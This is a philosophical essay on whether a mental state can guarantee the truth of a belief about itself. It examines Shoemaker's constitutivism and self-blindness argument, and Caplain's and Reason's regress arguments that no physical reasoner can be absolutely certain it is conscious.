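# Constitutivism and self-certainty: can a mental state guarantee that its own content is correct?

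## Self-knowledge, certainty and the physical basis of mental states

Constitutivism about self-knowledge is the view that a mental state at least partly constitutes the belief that one is in it, or vice versa. Its most prominent champion, as Cox notes in *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief* (2020), was the American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker (1931–2022). He set out his account of self-knowledge in three lectures published in 1994 as "Self-Knowledge and 'Inner Sense'".

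A woman can be wrong about most things. She may believe that the window is shut and then find it open. But if she wakes up stiff and judges that she is in pain, it is much harder to imagine her finding out that her back had not been hurting. In 1641, René Descartes imagined a demon powerful enough to deceive him about the whole external world, and held that even then it would be certain that he seemed to see, to hear and to feel warmth.

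Whether she could be certain that her answer is right is a separate question. A person might hold a belief of a kind that is never false but have no way of telling that it is of that kind. "Certain" also has several senses, and an argument that her answer must be true does not settle which of them she is entitled to claim.

### Infallibility and self-intimation

A self-belief is the belief that one is in a certain mental state, and the first-order state is the state that belief is about. A person is infallible about a kind of state if, necessarily, whenever she has the self-belief (B), she is in the first-order state (M). Conversely, a kind of state is self-intimating if, necessarily, whenever she is in M and certain stated conditions hold, she has B.

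Neither infallibility nor self-intimation entails the other. According to *A guide to Shoemaker's 'Self-knowledge and inner sense'* (2004), Shoemaker accepts that a soldier may not notice the pain of a wound until the battle is over. The soldier is in pain without believing that he is, so pain is not self-intimating in battle conditions. But he has no false belief about his pain, so he could still be infallible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* gives an example of the opposite case from Paul Churchland. Interrogators press a hot iron against a captured spy's back nineteen times, and the next time they secretly use an ice cube. The spy expects pain, reacts much as before, and for a moment believes that he is in pain. If Churchland describes the case correctly, this belief is false and the spy is not infallible. He may still notice every pain he has, so pain could be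 self-intimating for him.

The woman with the sore back has answered that she is in pain, and she wants to rule out believing this when she has no pain. Only infallibility would rule that out. A proof that she notices every pain she has would leave her answer just as open to that error.

Almost no one still defends infallibility as a claim about all mental states. People are notoriously bad at telling whether they are jealous, for example. But some of the standard counterexamples have little to do with introspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) describes Kate, who trusts her mother but believes, on her therapist's word, that she distrusts her. That belief came from testimony, so a defender of infallibility can exclude it by restricting the claim to beliefs that come from introspection. The restriction is reasonable, but anyone who relies on it must also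 be right that introspection alone produced the belief.

The experimental evidence is also narrower than it first looks. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Position strongly influenced the choices, yet nobody mentioned it when explaining their choice, and those asked about it denied that it had played any part. This is striking evidence that people can be wrong about the causes of their choices, but hardly evidence that they can be wrong about what they are feeling now, and Wilson later conceded that the results do not bear on people's access to their current states. Work on current experience is a greater threat to self-certainty. Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people are wrong even about their current visual experience. They take it to be clear across a broad field, but when they attend to anything away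 from the centre, they find that only a small part is sharp.

An older objection of principle, which David Armstrong drew from remarks by Ludwig Wittgenstein, is that talk of success has no meaning where failure is logically impossible, so an infallible self-belief could not be knowledge. That may be so, but the objection is about the word "knowledge", and it need not trouble someone who only wants her belief to be true.

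None of these cases shows someone wrongly believing that she is conscious. The spy who mistakes cold for pain is still having an experience, and so is the person with the blurry visual field. If any belief about one's own mind is infallible, the bare belief that one is conscious is a good candidate.

### Roles and the states that play them

Whether a pain and the belief that one is in pain are one thing or two depends on what mental states are. Shoemaker was a functionalist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines functionalism as the doctrine that what makes something a pain, a thought or a desire is the role it plays in the system it belongs to, whatever its internal make-up. This role consists of the state's causal relations to sensory stimulation, other mental states and behaviour. In a deliberately crude version, pain is the state that bodily injury tends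 to cause, and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be rid of the state, anxiety, and (unless some stronger desire interferes) wincing or moaning.

David Lewis showed how to write such a definition without using any mental words. One takes the generalisations about pain, replaces each name of a mental state with a variable, and says that there are states which fit the pattern:

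∃x ∃y ∃z ∃w (bodily injury tends to cause x, and x tends to produce y, z and w, and x tends to produce wincing or moaning).

Someone is in pain when she is in the state that takes the place of x. A serious version would use the same method but need a much longer sentence that also covers the roles of y, z and w.

The formula specifies a role but not what plays it. The physical state that plays the role in a given system is the realiser of the mental state in that system. Different systems may have different realisers for the same mental state. In humans, the realiser of pain might be the firing of certain nerve fibres, called C-fibres. In a Martian made of silicon, it might be a quite different state, but if that state played the same role, the Martian would be in pain too.

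A self-belief is also a mental state, so it has its own causal role and a realiser. Functionalism allows the realisers of two roles to overlap, and one physical state can play both roles, much as one employee can hold two posts. Shoemaker's account depends on this possibility and on a distinction between core and total realisers. The core realiser comes and goes with the mental state, while the total realiser also includes the standing facts that enable the core to play its causal role.

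Mental properties supervene on physical properties if two things cannot differ mentally without also differing physically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates the relation with a perfect forger, who copies an El Greco molecule for molecule. The copy may be worth less at auction, but it must have the same arrangement of colours and shapes, because that arrangement supervenes on the microscopic physical facts. Nearly everyone accepts that the mental supervenes on the physical in some sense, but philosophers disagree about how strong the "cannot" is. Supervenience alone does not explain how a physical state gives rise to a mental one. Functionalism offers an explanation in terms of roles and realisers.

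### Inner perception and constitution

The most natural account of introspection treats it as a kind of perception turned inwards. John Locke wrote that although the mind's perception of its own operations is not a sense, it is so like one that it "might properly enough be call'd internal Sense". In Armstrong's modern version, one part of the brain scans a mental state in another part and produces a belief about that state. He argued that the scanning state and the scanned state must be distinct because no state could be its own object of awareness, just as nobody can swallow himself whole.

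Shoemaker identified two conditions that any theory of this sort must meet, both quoted in *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge* (Parrott, 2017). The causal condition is that our mental states cause our beliefs about them. The independence condition is that these states exist independently of our knowing about them, and even of our having any mechanism for knowing about them.

If a pain and the self-belief about it are separate states joined by a causal link, the link can break. The scanner may fail to respond to a pain, leaving the person unaware of it, or respond when there is no pain, giving her a false self-belief. A fuel gauge can fail in the same way. After years of accurate readings, a wiring fault can still hold the needle at "full" when the tank is empty. Armstrong even allowed that one person's scanner might, in principle, connect to another person's mind and detect the mental states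 there.

Introspection can still be reliable on this view. A scanner could be right every time it operates, and many philosophers who favour inner perception hold that such reliability is enough for knowledge, even if the person knows nothing about the mechanism. The woman with the sore back may well know that she is in pain. But the inner-perception theorist cannot offer her a truth guarantee, meaning that her belief about her own state could not exist unless it were true. However well the scanner works, it could have been wrong on this occasion.

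Constitutivists deny that a mental state and the person's awareness of it are two separate states joined by a link. When someone watches a butterfly, the watching is separate from the butterfly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* reports that Shoemaker thought it misleading to look for the same division in a person's awareness of her own cheerfulness. Part of his reason was that if people knew their mental states by inner perception, there could be a rational person who had ordinary pains and beliefs, and the concepts of pain and belief, but could learn about her own only by watching her behaviour. He thought such a person impossible.

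But "not separate" is ambiguous. It could mean that believing that one is in pain is part of being in pain. Nobody could then be in pain without having the belief, so pain would be self-intimating. It could also mean that being in pain is part of believing that one is. Nobody could then have the belief without being in pain, so the belief would be infallible. Parrott compares such claims to the relation between scarlet and red. Being red is part of being scarlet, so nothing can be scarlet without being red, but many things are red without being scarlet. A constitutivist who establishes one of the claims about pain has not thereby established the other.

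Accounts of Shoemaker's view differ on this point. Cox says that the first-order state partly constitutes the self-belief, and Parrott quotes a late formulation in which the belief that one believes something has the first-order belief as "an essential part". Both would support infallibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reverses the relation, so that for a rational creature, to feel pain is in part to believe that one is in pain. That would support self-intimation, which would not guarantee that the woman's "yes" is correct. *Self-Intimation and Second-Order Belief* (Shoemaker, 2012) defends the constitutive relation only for beliefs that are "available" to guide a person's reasoning and action. A guarantee about those beliefs would not automatically extend to pain or consciousness.

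Parrott himself thinks that the states are wholly distinct. He points out that we seem able to imagine a person who believes something without believing that she does, and a person who believes that she believes something when she does not. We also seem to meet real people of both sorts. He does not regard this as decisive, and it probably isn't, since what we can imagine is an uncertain guide to what is possible. But the constitutivist still has to explain the apparent cases of error.

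### Believing and reporting

Suppose the woman says, "I'm in pain." Her utterance is a self-report, an output in which one says that one is in a certain mental state. It is at most an effect of her self-belief, and a self-report can occur without such a belief. An actor can say the same words while feeling fine and believing that he feels fine. Expressivists hold that even a sincere "I'm in pain" can come directly from the pain, as a wince does, without any judgement. A self-belief can also occur without a report, as when someone suffers quietly.

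The distinction between self-belief and self-report limits what constitutivism could achieve. A pain might be part of the belief that one is in pain, but it is not part of the spoken or written words that report it, so any guarantee of truth attaches to the belief. Someone who hears the woman's words must still work out whether she has the belief, and how that belief is constituted doesn't help them do so. Similarly, a machine programmed to print "Yes" whenever a user asks whether it is conscious produces a self-report, but writing that program does not give the machine a self-belief.

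### An argument from fallible processes

Catherine Reason's *A Theoretical Solution of the Mind-Body Problem* (2017) and its journal version, *A No-Go Theorem for the Mind–Body Problem* (2019), defend an argument that Gilbert Caplain first outlined in 1995 for computing machines. The argument concerns what Reason calls self-certainty, the capacity to establish with absolute certainty that one is conscious. This certainty must exclude every possibility of error and must not depend on further assumptions. But a person need not be right about what kind of conscious state she is in, so a dreamer would qualify.

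The argument extends Descartes's demon from the senses to introspection. If mental processes supervene on physical ones, then some physical process produces the verdict "yes, I am conscious". Any physical process can go wrong, and a physical system can check one process only by running another, which can also go wrong. So no physical system can be certain that it is conscious. Reason, who holds that healthy human beings do have this certainty, concludes that they are not purely physical systems.

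On the inner-perception picture, the argument is very hard to resist, at least as far as the claim that a physical system could not be certain that it is conscious. The system's judgement that it is conscious is a separate state from its consciousness, so a faulty scanner could deliver the same yes in an unconscious system. Constitutivism instead makes consciousness part of the judgement. If the physical state that records the yes includes the physical basis of consciousness, then that state cannot occur in an unconscious system, however badly the rest of the machinery is working. Reason grants that "self-certainty might be allowable if constitutivism is true", but objects that the system would then have to establish that constitutivism is true, using another fallible process. The dispute is therefore about whether a shared physical basis rules out a false yes, and whether the person who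 answers yes must also be certain that it does.

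## The argument that no physical reasoner can be certain it is conscious

### Caplain's conscious automaton

The argument began as a claim about computers. Gilbert Caplain, a researcher at the French engineering school ENPC, outlined it in *Mind <> Computer* (1995), a special issue of the computing journal Informatica on whether artificial intelligence could ever amount to a mind. He argued against the view that the human mind is an automaton, meaning a physical system whose complex operations are all computations.

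Caplain distinguishes knowledge from mere belief. In his strict sense, someone knows a thing only if she is in a conscious state that guarantees its truth, so a belief that happens to be true does not count. He holds that every conscious being knows at least one thing, that "there is conscious impression there", even if she does not put it into words. She has only her own consciousness to go on, so she must be able to check this knowledge from the inside. Caplain calls this ability reflexivity. He finds it paradoxical and does not try to prove that anyone has it, since a proof would have to start from things the prover already knew for certain. He accepts it because the alternative is a scepticism on which nobody knows anything.

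A computer's records, by contrast, are separate from the facts they describe. If the last line of a notebook reads "Everything in this notebook is true," that line is no evidence for the others, because anyone could add it to a notebook full of mistakes. Caplain's principle of cognitive separation generalises the point. If Σ is the set of statements that an automaton has recorded by some method, and T is the statement "Everything in Σ is true," then the presence of T in Σ does not guarantee to anyone that T is true. The method might record only truths, and an engineer might confirm this by comparing the machine with the part of the world its records describe, but she could not confirm it from the records alone.

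Caplain then supposes that some automaton is conscious, and argues as follows:

1. The automaton has some method of recording what it knows for certain. Let Σ be everything it has recorded by that method.
2. It knows for certain that whatever it knows for certain is true. So T is in Σ.
3. The presence of T in Σ is enough to guarantee to the automaton that T is true. Its only alternative would be to inspect its own workings and infer that its records are reliable. But it would already have to be certain of the principles it used in the inspection, so it would be relying on T in order to establish T.

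Step 3 contradicts cognitive separation, so Caplain concludes that no automaton is conscious. He accepts that building a machine might bring a consciousness into existence, as the growth of a brain does, but denies that this consciousness would be part of the machine's computations. He calls this position "weak dualism".

Bojadžiev (2000), in *Is Consciousness not a Computational Property?*, objects that step 3 works by elimination. Caplain never shows how having T on record could guarantee T. He argues that self-inspection could not provide the guarantee and assumes that nothing else could. This reasoning would work if he had ruled out every alternative, but he considers only self-inspection. He does not consider a record that could exist only if what it recorded were true, and constitutivists think the belief that one is conscious is such a record.

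Bojadžiev also points out that the argument has very little to do with automata. Caplain doesn't use their defining features, such as a fixed number of internal states or rules for moving between them. If the argument worked, it would apply to anything that records information, including people. Caplain avoids this result only by assuming cognitive separation for automata but not for consciousness, which is more or less what he set out to prove. Bojadžiev suggests that automata might be in the same position as people, who settle for what seems evident and revise it if they must.

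In explaining how a machine might check itself, Bojadžiev wrongly compares the presence of T in Σ to saying "I can speak". That sentence is true whenever someone says it, but a single falsehood anywhere in Σ makes T false, whether or not T is in Σ. His idea of a process that observes itself and registers its own effects works better, because a record that such a process was running might be right every time it occurred. He acknowledges that he does not show how to build such a process.

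### A check on the checker

Reason (2016), in *Consciousness is not a physically provable property*, uses Caplain's outline to argue for the more modest conclusion that no computing machine can be *certain* that it is conscious, though it might still be conscious. Reason also replaces Caplain's whole body of certain knowledge with the answer to one question, which makes the argument much easier to assess.

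Suppose that a machine, M, has to find out whether it is conscious. Let E be 1 if it is and 0 if it is not. A computation P takes E as its input, and its output X is M's answer:

X = P(E)

If P works properly, X is YES when E is 1, and NO when E is 0 or when M cannot tell. But there could also be a malformed computation, BadP, such that

BadP(0) = YES

A machine running BadP would conclude that it was conscious when it was not. To rule this out, M must check P, which it can do only by running another computation, P′, that outputs YES if P is accurate. But P′ might be malformed too, so M needs P″ to check P′, and so on without end. The problem remains even if P and P′ are the same computation, because checking P is a different task from detecting consciousness, and a computation can do one well and the other badly.

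Reason extends the argument beyond computers by letting P be any physical process, by which she means anything that exists objectively and can change over time. She adds that each check would need some minimum length of time or, if the checks all ran at once, some minimum volume of space. A physical system that completed the series would therefore have to be infinitely slow or infinitely large.

The argument assumes that M can reason deductively as well as a human can, and that it is "honest", meaning that no built-in bias prevents it from following a valid inference. Without these assumptions, one could wire a machine to answer YES, and it would never have the doubts the argument is meant to raise.

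The argument does not show that P is malformed. M's answer may be correct, and P may never go wrong, but M cannot establish this. Reason also remarks that the word "physical" is redundant here, because the same problem arises for any process that outputs M's answer, so long as E does not determine that answer directly. If this is right, the problem arises because a process comes between a system's consciousness and its verdict, and it would remain even if that process were nonphysical.

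### From unproved to uncertain

A year later, Reason rebuilt the argument to cover every yes/no question. For any proposition, M's evidence state is now the state that records M's answer. A process of type P puts M in the state YES if the proposition is true and NO if it is not. For any such process, there could also be a process of type R that does the reverse. An engineer could make one by adding a component that swaps "true" and "false" before the original process runs. Since a YES from a type R process means the proposition is false, M can conclude nothing from its own YES unless it knows which type of process it has.

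Reason then introduces the axiom of fallibility: one cannot be certain that a physical process performs a given function without ascertaining something about that process. In the journal version, Reason compares this to drawing a pebble from a bag of pebbles of different colours, where nobody can tell the pebble's colour without examining it. The axiom implies only that M cannot work out by pure logic that the process it actually has is a good one. M may be able to deduce what that process *should* do, but it has to examine the process to find out what it does. Despite its name, the axiom does not imply that every process sometimes fails, and it applies to a perfect process as much as to a poor one.

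M could check by examining the process itself or by comparing its inputs with its outputs. Either way, M must answer another yes/no question, which requires another physical process if physicalism is true. That process might be of type P or type R, so M must check it as well. Reason numbers the questions. Question 1 is whether M answered question 0 correctly, question 2 is whether M answered question 1 correctly, and so on without end. The journal version adds that even infinitely many checks would not be enough. For any set of checking processes, M can ask whether every process in the set is of type R, and Reason argues that no process in the set answers that question.

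So far, this shows only that M cannot prove its processes accurate. Reason notes that M might still conclude, correctly, that they are accurate. The argument therefore has a second stage, in which M goes through the same reasoning itself. M reasons as well as a human reader, who can see that M cannot prove its processes accurate. Reason also assumes that human reasoning is sound in principle, so that further reasoning can correct any mistake it makes. M can therefore prove the same result about itself, and it can then no longer treat its YES as certain. This holds even if M does not know that it is a physical system, because it can still reason that if it is one, a process of type R may have produced its answer.

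The second stage works only if being certain requires being able to rule out this sort of failure, and Reason defines certainty that way. M is certain of a proposition if it can correctly decide that its evidence state is not mistaken in any world that, for all M knows, might be the actual one. Given this definition, the step from "I cannot prove that my processes are accurate" to "I am not certain" is good. But someone who thinks that the woman with the sore back is certain of her pain may have a less demanding notion in mind.

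### The Gemini couplet and the certainty lemma

Reason named the two halves of the 2017 proof after the twins Castor and Pollux. Castor is the claim that M can be certain of an answer only if it can rule out that the process behind the answer has failed, which raises a new question. Pollux is the observation that Castor applies to the new question too. Reason (2018), in *A Theoretical Limit to Physicalism*, compresses the result, now the Gemini theorem, into a couplet that would fit on the back of an envelope:

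- A physical system can answer a yes/no question only by means of a physical process.
- It can establish that a physical process is correct only by answering a new yes/no question.

The same article sets out a longer argument, the certainty lemma, as a proof by contradiction. With "I am conscious" as the proposition, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose that M is certain that it is conscious.
2. By physicalism, some physical process, X, produces M's answer.
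3. By the axiom of fallibility, M can deduce that X may be faulty. If X is faulty, the answer may be wrong, and then M cannot be certain of it.
4. So M needs some way of determining that X is working correctly. By physicalism, this too must be a physical process.
5. That process cannot be X, because M is relying on it to show that X works. It must be a new process, X′.
6. X′ may also be faulty, so M needs a process to check X′. It cannot be X′, for the reason in step 5. It cannot be X either, since M has no right to rely on X until X′ has shown that X works.
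7. M therefore needs a further process, X″, and then another, without end. M cannot complete the series, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

In the 2017 version, Reason ended the lemma by rejecting physicalism. That does not follow, because the contradiction comes from physicalism together with the supposition that M is certain, and either could be given up. The 2018 and journal versions correct this by rejecting M's certainty instead. The corrected lemma has no consequences for human beings without the further premise that they have the certainty M lacks.

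Much of the disagreement about the lemma concerns step 4. A process may be incapable of error even though M cannot rule error out. Reason illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which is true in every possible world. A typical nineteenth-century mathematician could not have been certain of that, so for her the theorem might have been false. The illustration is good, and it makes the argument harder for constitutivists to answer, because they have to do more than show that a false YES is impossible. But Reason also insists that the lemma assumes nothing about the nature of certainty, and step 4 looks very much like such an assumption. It excludes a system that is certain because of how its answer is produced but has never examined that process. Reason gives Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" the same reply she gives constitutivism, that M would first have to establish the premise.

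Readers sometimes compare the theorem with J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose's argument that Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that the human mind is more than a machine. Reason thinks the resemblance is superficial. Her proof does not use Gödel's theorems. It concerns the difference between an abstract logical system and the physical system that is supposed to run it, which might run the logic perfectly and still not be certain that it does.

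### Three worlds and a diagonal process

Reason (2023), in *A Formalizable Proof of the No-Supervenience Theorem*, which she has since revised, moves the argument into modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. The difficulty for M now goes by the name of the three-worlds problem. In a simple version, M asks whether it is conscious, and there are three ways things could be:

| World | Is M conscious? | M's evidence state | M's answer is |
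|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | Yes | YES | correct |
| W2 | No | YES | wrong |
| W3 | No | NO | correct |

M could also be conscious and answer NO, but that would be a failure to notice its consciousness, not a false YES. M finds itself in the state YES, so it can exclude W3, where it answers NO. It cannot exclude W2 on the same basis, because it answers YES there too and its evidence state is the same as in W1. It would need to know that the process behind its YES was working, and the same three possibilities arise for that belief. A constitutivist will want to rule out W2 on the ground that an unconscious system could not be in that evidence state.

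The table runs together two kinds of possibility: what could have been the case, and what might be the case for all M knows. Reason thinks this mixture prevented earlier versions from being put into standard modal logic. To get round it, she borrows the idea of an inference device from David Wolpert, who showed in 2008 that anything physical that can observe, predict and remember shares one underlying mathematical form. Reason's simplified device asks whether a proposition p is true and, when it is working correctly, enters the state W(p) only if p is true. The device is reliable about p if

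□(W(p) → p)

or in words: necessarily, if the device is in state W(p), then p is true. This has the same form as the definition of infallibility, with W(p) in place of the self-belief.

Reason then restricts what M can take for granted. It may use the axioms and theorems of modal logic, and it must find out everything else by means of some inference device. Under this restriction, a statement counts as possibly false if it is not a theorem. Reason also stipulates that a process is real only if more than one observer could observe it. M cannot prove by logic alone that there are any other observers, and she argues that it therefore cannot prove by logic alone that its own process is not of type R. It follows that

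◊(W(p) ∧ ¬p)

which means that M could be in the state W(p) when p is false. M can derive this for itself, and it contradicts the definition of a reliable device.

But "could" has a weak sense here. Under Reason's restriction, it would still count as possible for water not to be H₂O, because that water is H₂O is not a theorem of logic. Chemists had to discover it, yet many philosophers agree with Saul Kripke that water could not have been anything else. Reason mentions Kripke's view in a footnote and sets it aside because it requires an extra axiom. The view matters for constitutivism because, if consciousness is part of the state that records the YES, the connection between them is necessary in Kripke's sense, which is compatible with Reason's formula. The formula shows that M could not learn of the connection from logic alone, and few constitutivists would have expected M to do so.

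M might try to avoid this problem by adding an axiom that all its processes are sound. Reason's reply is the "diagonal limitation" of the paper's subtitle. Let S be the set of all the processes that M uses to establish p, and suppose M knows that none of them is of type R. Some process must have produced this knowledge, and Reason labels it X-diagonal. If X-diagonal is outside S, S was not the complete set. If it is inside S, it is one of the processes it has to certify, and it will return YES whether or not it is sound. Suppose X-diagonal is itself of type R. The correct answer to "Are all the processes in S sound?" is then NO, and since X-diagonal reverses the correct answer, it gives YES. M can assume that X-diagonal is sound, but cannot establish this from X-diagonal's output.

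Reason notes that the theorem applies to theories, not directly to systems. According to the theorem, no physicalist theory can consistently describe something that both reasons with modal logic and has self-certainty. The theorem also covers only theories on which all physical processes are objective, meaning that several observers could observe them. It would not apply to a physicalist theory that allowed private physical processes, though Reason expects such a theory to be hard to construct.

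She also distinguishes a "formalizable" proof from a formal one. The steps of a formalizable proof are detailed enough that turning each into a formal derivation should be a technicality, and she accepts that deciding when a proof has reached that stage is a matter of judgement. None of her versions is a line-by-line derivation that a computer could check. In the journal version, she explained that a full derivation would need a way to encode notions such as "objectively real" and "physical existence", and that she could not guarantee one existed. A machine-checked proof would be welcome, but it probably wouldn't settle much, because it would confirm that the conclusion follows from the axioms and definitions, and critics are more likely to object to the axioms and definitions themselves.

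### How close checking can get

An endless series of checks need not leave M in much doubt. Suppose it begins with even odds that X is working. It then runs a series of independent checks, each 99% reliable, so that a check passes a working process 99 times in 100 and a faulty process only once in 100. Each pass multiplies the odds in favour of X by 0.99/0.01, or 99. After one pass, the odds are 99 to 1 and the probability that X is working is 0.99. After two passes, the odds are 9,801 to 1 and the probability is 0.9999. After n passes, it is

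99ⁿ / (99ⁿ + 1)

which gets closer and closer to 1 but never reaches it. Ten passes would leave a chance of error of about one in 90 billion billion.

That is certainty for any practical purpose, and Reason did not dispute it in the 2017 version. She stressed that her theorem concerned only *absolute* certainty, and that a physical system might be reasonably certain of being conscious, or certain given some further assumption. The woman with the sore back could be as sure that she is conscious as she is of anything else without contradicting the theorem.

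The example's weak point is its assumption that the checks are independent. Processes in one brain share a blood supply, and a drug or a blow to the head may disable several of them together. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a single fault makes every check return a pass, whatever the state of X. Two passes then give a probability of only about 0.99, not 0.9999, and a third pass does not raise it. Real checks could therefore leave a reasoner well short of certainty even without an infinite regress.

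In the latest version, Reason draws a much stronger conclusion, that M cannot establish any empirical proposition "with any quantifiable degree of confidence" without additional assumptions. Let q be the proposition that M can establish p with a probability of at least k, where k is greater than zero (otherwise q is trivially true). q is also empirical, so M cannot establish it either. In the example, M would first have to show that each check was 99% reliable and that the checks were independent, which would require further checks.

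This is true, but the same holds for anyone who assigns a probability to anything. A weather forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 70% assumes that her instruments work, and people don't consider this a flaw in the forecast. If depending on assumptions deprives a physical system of all quantifiable confidence, it also deprives the forecaster of hers, whether or not she is purely physical. A contrast between people and physical systems would therefore need another basis, and Reason bases it on the absolute certainty that people are supposed to have about their own consciousness.

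### From physical systems to people

Physicalists can accept the theorem that no physical system has self-certainty and conclude that people, being physical systems, don't have it either. Reason's conclusion that people are not wholly physical needs the further premise that healthy, conscious people do have self-certainty. In *The 'No-Supervenience' Theorem and its Implications for Theories of Consciousness*, she applies the theorem to four materialist and non-materialist theories, including Keith Frankish's illusionism and David Chalmers's property dualism, and concludes that it rules out all four as they stand.

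In the 2018 article, Reason describes the premise about people as an empirical matter that no theoretical argument could establish. But she thinks those who deny it have not considered that they would have to say they cannot be certain of having even the illusion of consciousness, or of not being dead.

This conclusion is less troubling than it sounds, because a person who lacks self-certainty in Reason's sense may still know that she is alive, have no doubt about it, and hold a belief that could not have been false. She lacks only a way of establishing it that excludes every possibility of error and depends on no assumptions. It is not obvious that people can tell by introspection whether they have such a way. They may well notice that they cannot bring themselves to doubt that they are conscious, but a physical system could be in the same condition.

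A deeper problem is that the argument seems to threaten people's certainty even if they are not physical. In 2016, Reason pointed out that M need not believe it is a machine, as long as it cannot establish with certainty that it is not one. But then a person with an immaterial mind who has just read the argument should be as uncertain as M, unless she can already establish that no physical process produced her verdict. Reason's later versions explain why physical processes are special. A physical process has properties that exist independently of anyone's awareness of them, so there is a hidden fact about whether it is of type P or type R, while a purely subjective process has no such hidden fact. This may explain why the immaterial person could not go wrong, but not how she could tell that she was immaterial. She would need to be able to tell, because Reason does not let M rely on a guarantee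 that M has not established.

If the premise about people is true, Reason expects it to have measurable consequences. For example, volunteers could study the argument and then decide whether they are conscious. A physical system that reasoned as they do would have to conclude that the question was undecidable, but the volunteers would confidently answer yes. So either their thoughts diverge drastically from what happens in their brains, or their minds force their brains off the course that physics alone would have determined. Reason argues that the second possibility would violate the conservation of energy, and she uses χ for the size of the violation.

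In the 2017 version, Reason suggests looking for it by comparing the energy that a small region of the brain produces with the energy that the region consumes, after allowing for energy that flows in or out. Production might show up in measurements of blood oxygen, glucose uptake or the breakdown of ATP, the molecule that fuels cells. Consumption might show up in the magnetic fields around active neurons. She acknowledges that it takes at least 50,000 neurons to produce a detectable magnetic field, that measuring the flow of energy between neighbouring regions is not practical, and that positive and negative effects in different places might cancel out. Existing imaging methods also assume that energy is conserved, so they do not distinguish between production and consumption. She reports no measurements and ends the preprint by asking for help designing an experiment.

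A failure to find χ would be hard to interpret. In the 2016 paper, Reason describes an interpretation of quantum mechanics, single mind Q, under which the effect might be partly concealed. A changed course also need not involve a change in energy, since a magnetic field bends the path of a moving charged particle without altering the particle's energy. If an immaterial mind could influence a brain, it is unclear why it could not do so in a similar way.

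### Related arguments

Reason regards three other recent arguments as similar to hers, though not equivalent. Christian List argues that physicalism cannot account for first-personal facts because third-person facts do not settle them. His argument does not involve fallible processes or a regress, and it does not require anyone to be certain of anything. The question in the title of Shan Gao's 2024 preprint, *Does the Conscious Mind Obey the Laws of Physics?*, bears more on Reason's prediction about energy than on her regress.

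Kim (2025), in *The Epistemic Asymmetry of Consciousness Self-Reports*, considers AI systems that deny being conscious. Kim assumes that a valid judgement about one's own consciousness requires direct experiential access to one's mental states, and that anything with such access is conscious. If so, no system can validly judge that it is not conscious, because an unconscious system cannot make a valid judgement on the matter and a conscious system that made this one would be wrong. A system's claim to be conscious may come from a valid self-judgement or from imitation of human speech, so the claim alone does not establish whether the system is conscious.

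Kim concludes that denials provide no evidence that a system is not conscious. This goes too far. Even if a denial never comes from a valid self-judgement, it could still be a good sign that the system is unconscious, for example if developers trained only unconscious systems to produce it. The argument is also neutral on physicalism. In Kim's sense, a judgement is valid only if it is true and rests on direct access, so a physical system could in principle make one. But the definition would not help a system determine whether its own "yes" was valid.

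## Shoemaker's account: one physical basis for a state and the belief about it

Shoemaker developed his account before Caplain and Reason published their arguments, and his aim was to challenge the theory that introspection is a kind of inner perception, not to give anyone absolute certainty. In *Self-knowledge and “inner sense.” Lecture II*, Shoemaker (1996) wanted a position between two pictures of the mind. On the picture he calls Cartesian, a person is aware of all her mental states, and her judgements about them are infallible. On the opposite picture, her mental states are as logically independent of her introspective knowledge as mountains are of anyone's seeing them. On the position Shoemaker wanted, a rational person can overlook a pain or a belief but cannot lack introspective access to her pains and beliefs altogether.

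### Self-blindness

Someone is self-blind to a kind of mental state if she has states of that kind, and the concept of them, but no introspective access to them. She can still find out about them as other people could, by watching what she does or by having a scientist examine her brain. Shoemaker's comparison is with ordinary blindness. Blind people are as rational as anyone else and can think about things they cannot see, but they lack one mechanism for detecting what is around them. If introspection also depended on a detecting mechanism, as Byrne and Paul explain in *Shoemaker on self-blindness* (2015), that mechanism could fail and leave the person's reason and concepts intact. Shoemaker therefore argues:

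1. If introspection were inner perception, self-blindness would be possible.
2. Self-blindness is not possible.
3. So introspection is not inner perception.

Step 2 is a claim about what could happen in principle, so the lack of clear clinical cases of people who feel pain but are never introspectively aware of it does not by itself establish the claim. Everyday lapses do not refute it either. A soldier who notices his wound only after the battle has missed one pain, but to be self-blind he would have to be unable to notice any. A dog that feels pain without having beliefs about it is also not self-blind, because it lacks the concept of pain.

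### George and the rain

Shoemaker's main argument for step 2 concerns George, an imaginary man with normal intelligence, rationality and concepts who is supposedly self-blind to his beliefs. One would expect George's conversation to reveal his self-blindness. If he saw rain through the window but had no idea whether he believed that it was raining, he might well say, "It's raining, but I don't believe that it is."

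The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that a remark like this is absurd even though it could be true. Shoemaker argues that George would see the absurdity as easily as anyone else and avoid the remark. If someone asked him whether he believed it was raining, he would realise that he should say yes exactly when he would say yes to "Is it raining?" He could even learn to use "I believe" to soften an assertion, as people do when they say "I believe the keys are in my office" on a hunch. He would then behave just like a person with ordinary self-knowledge. In that case, Shoemaker asks, how can we be sure that self-blindness is not the normal human condition? He thinks it better to conclude that George was never self-blind.

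George may not be able to get this far. Byrne and Paul imagine a self-blind man who knows that the cat has come in soaking wet and that the forecast is for rain. He also notices that he is going out without an umbrella, carrying papers that rain would ruin. The cat and the forecast suggest that it is raining, but his lack of an umbrella suggests that he does not believe it. He ought to be puzzled, which would reveal that he is self-blind.

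Shoemaker replied to an objection of this kind by saying that the man has left out some evidence. The man has excellent evidence of rain, and people with such evidence usually believe that it is raining, so perhaps he has just mislaid his umbrella. But he has the wet cat as evidence only if he believes that the cat is wet. If he can count that belief among the facts about himself, he already knows one of his own beliefs, which Shoemaker is not entitled to assume. This objection to Shoemaker's reply is good but perhaps not fatal, because the man might work out, as an onlooker could, that he was standing in the hall with his eyes open when the cat came in.

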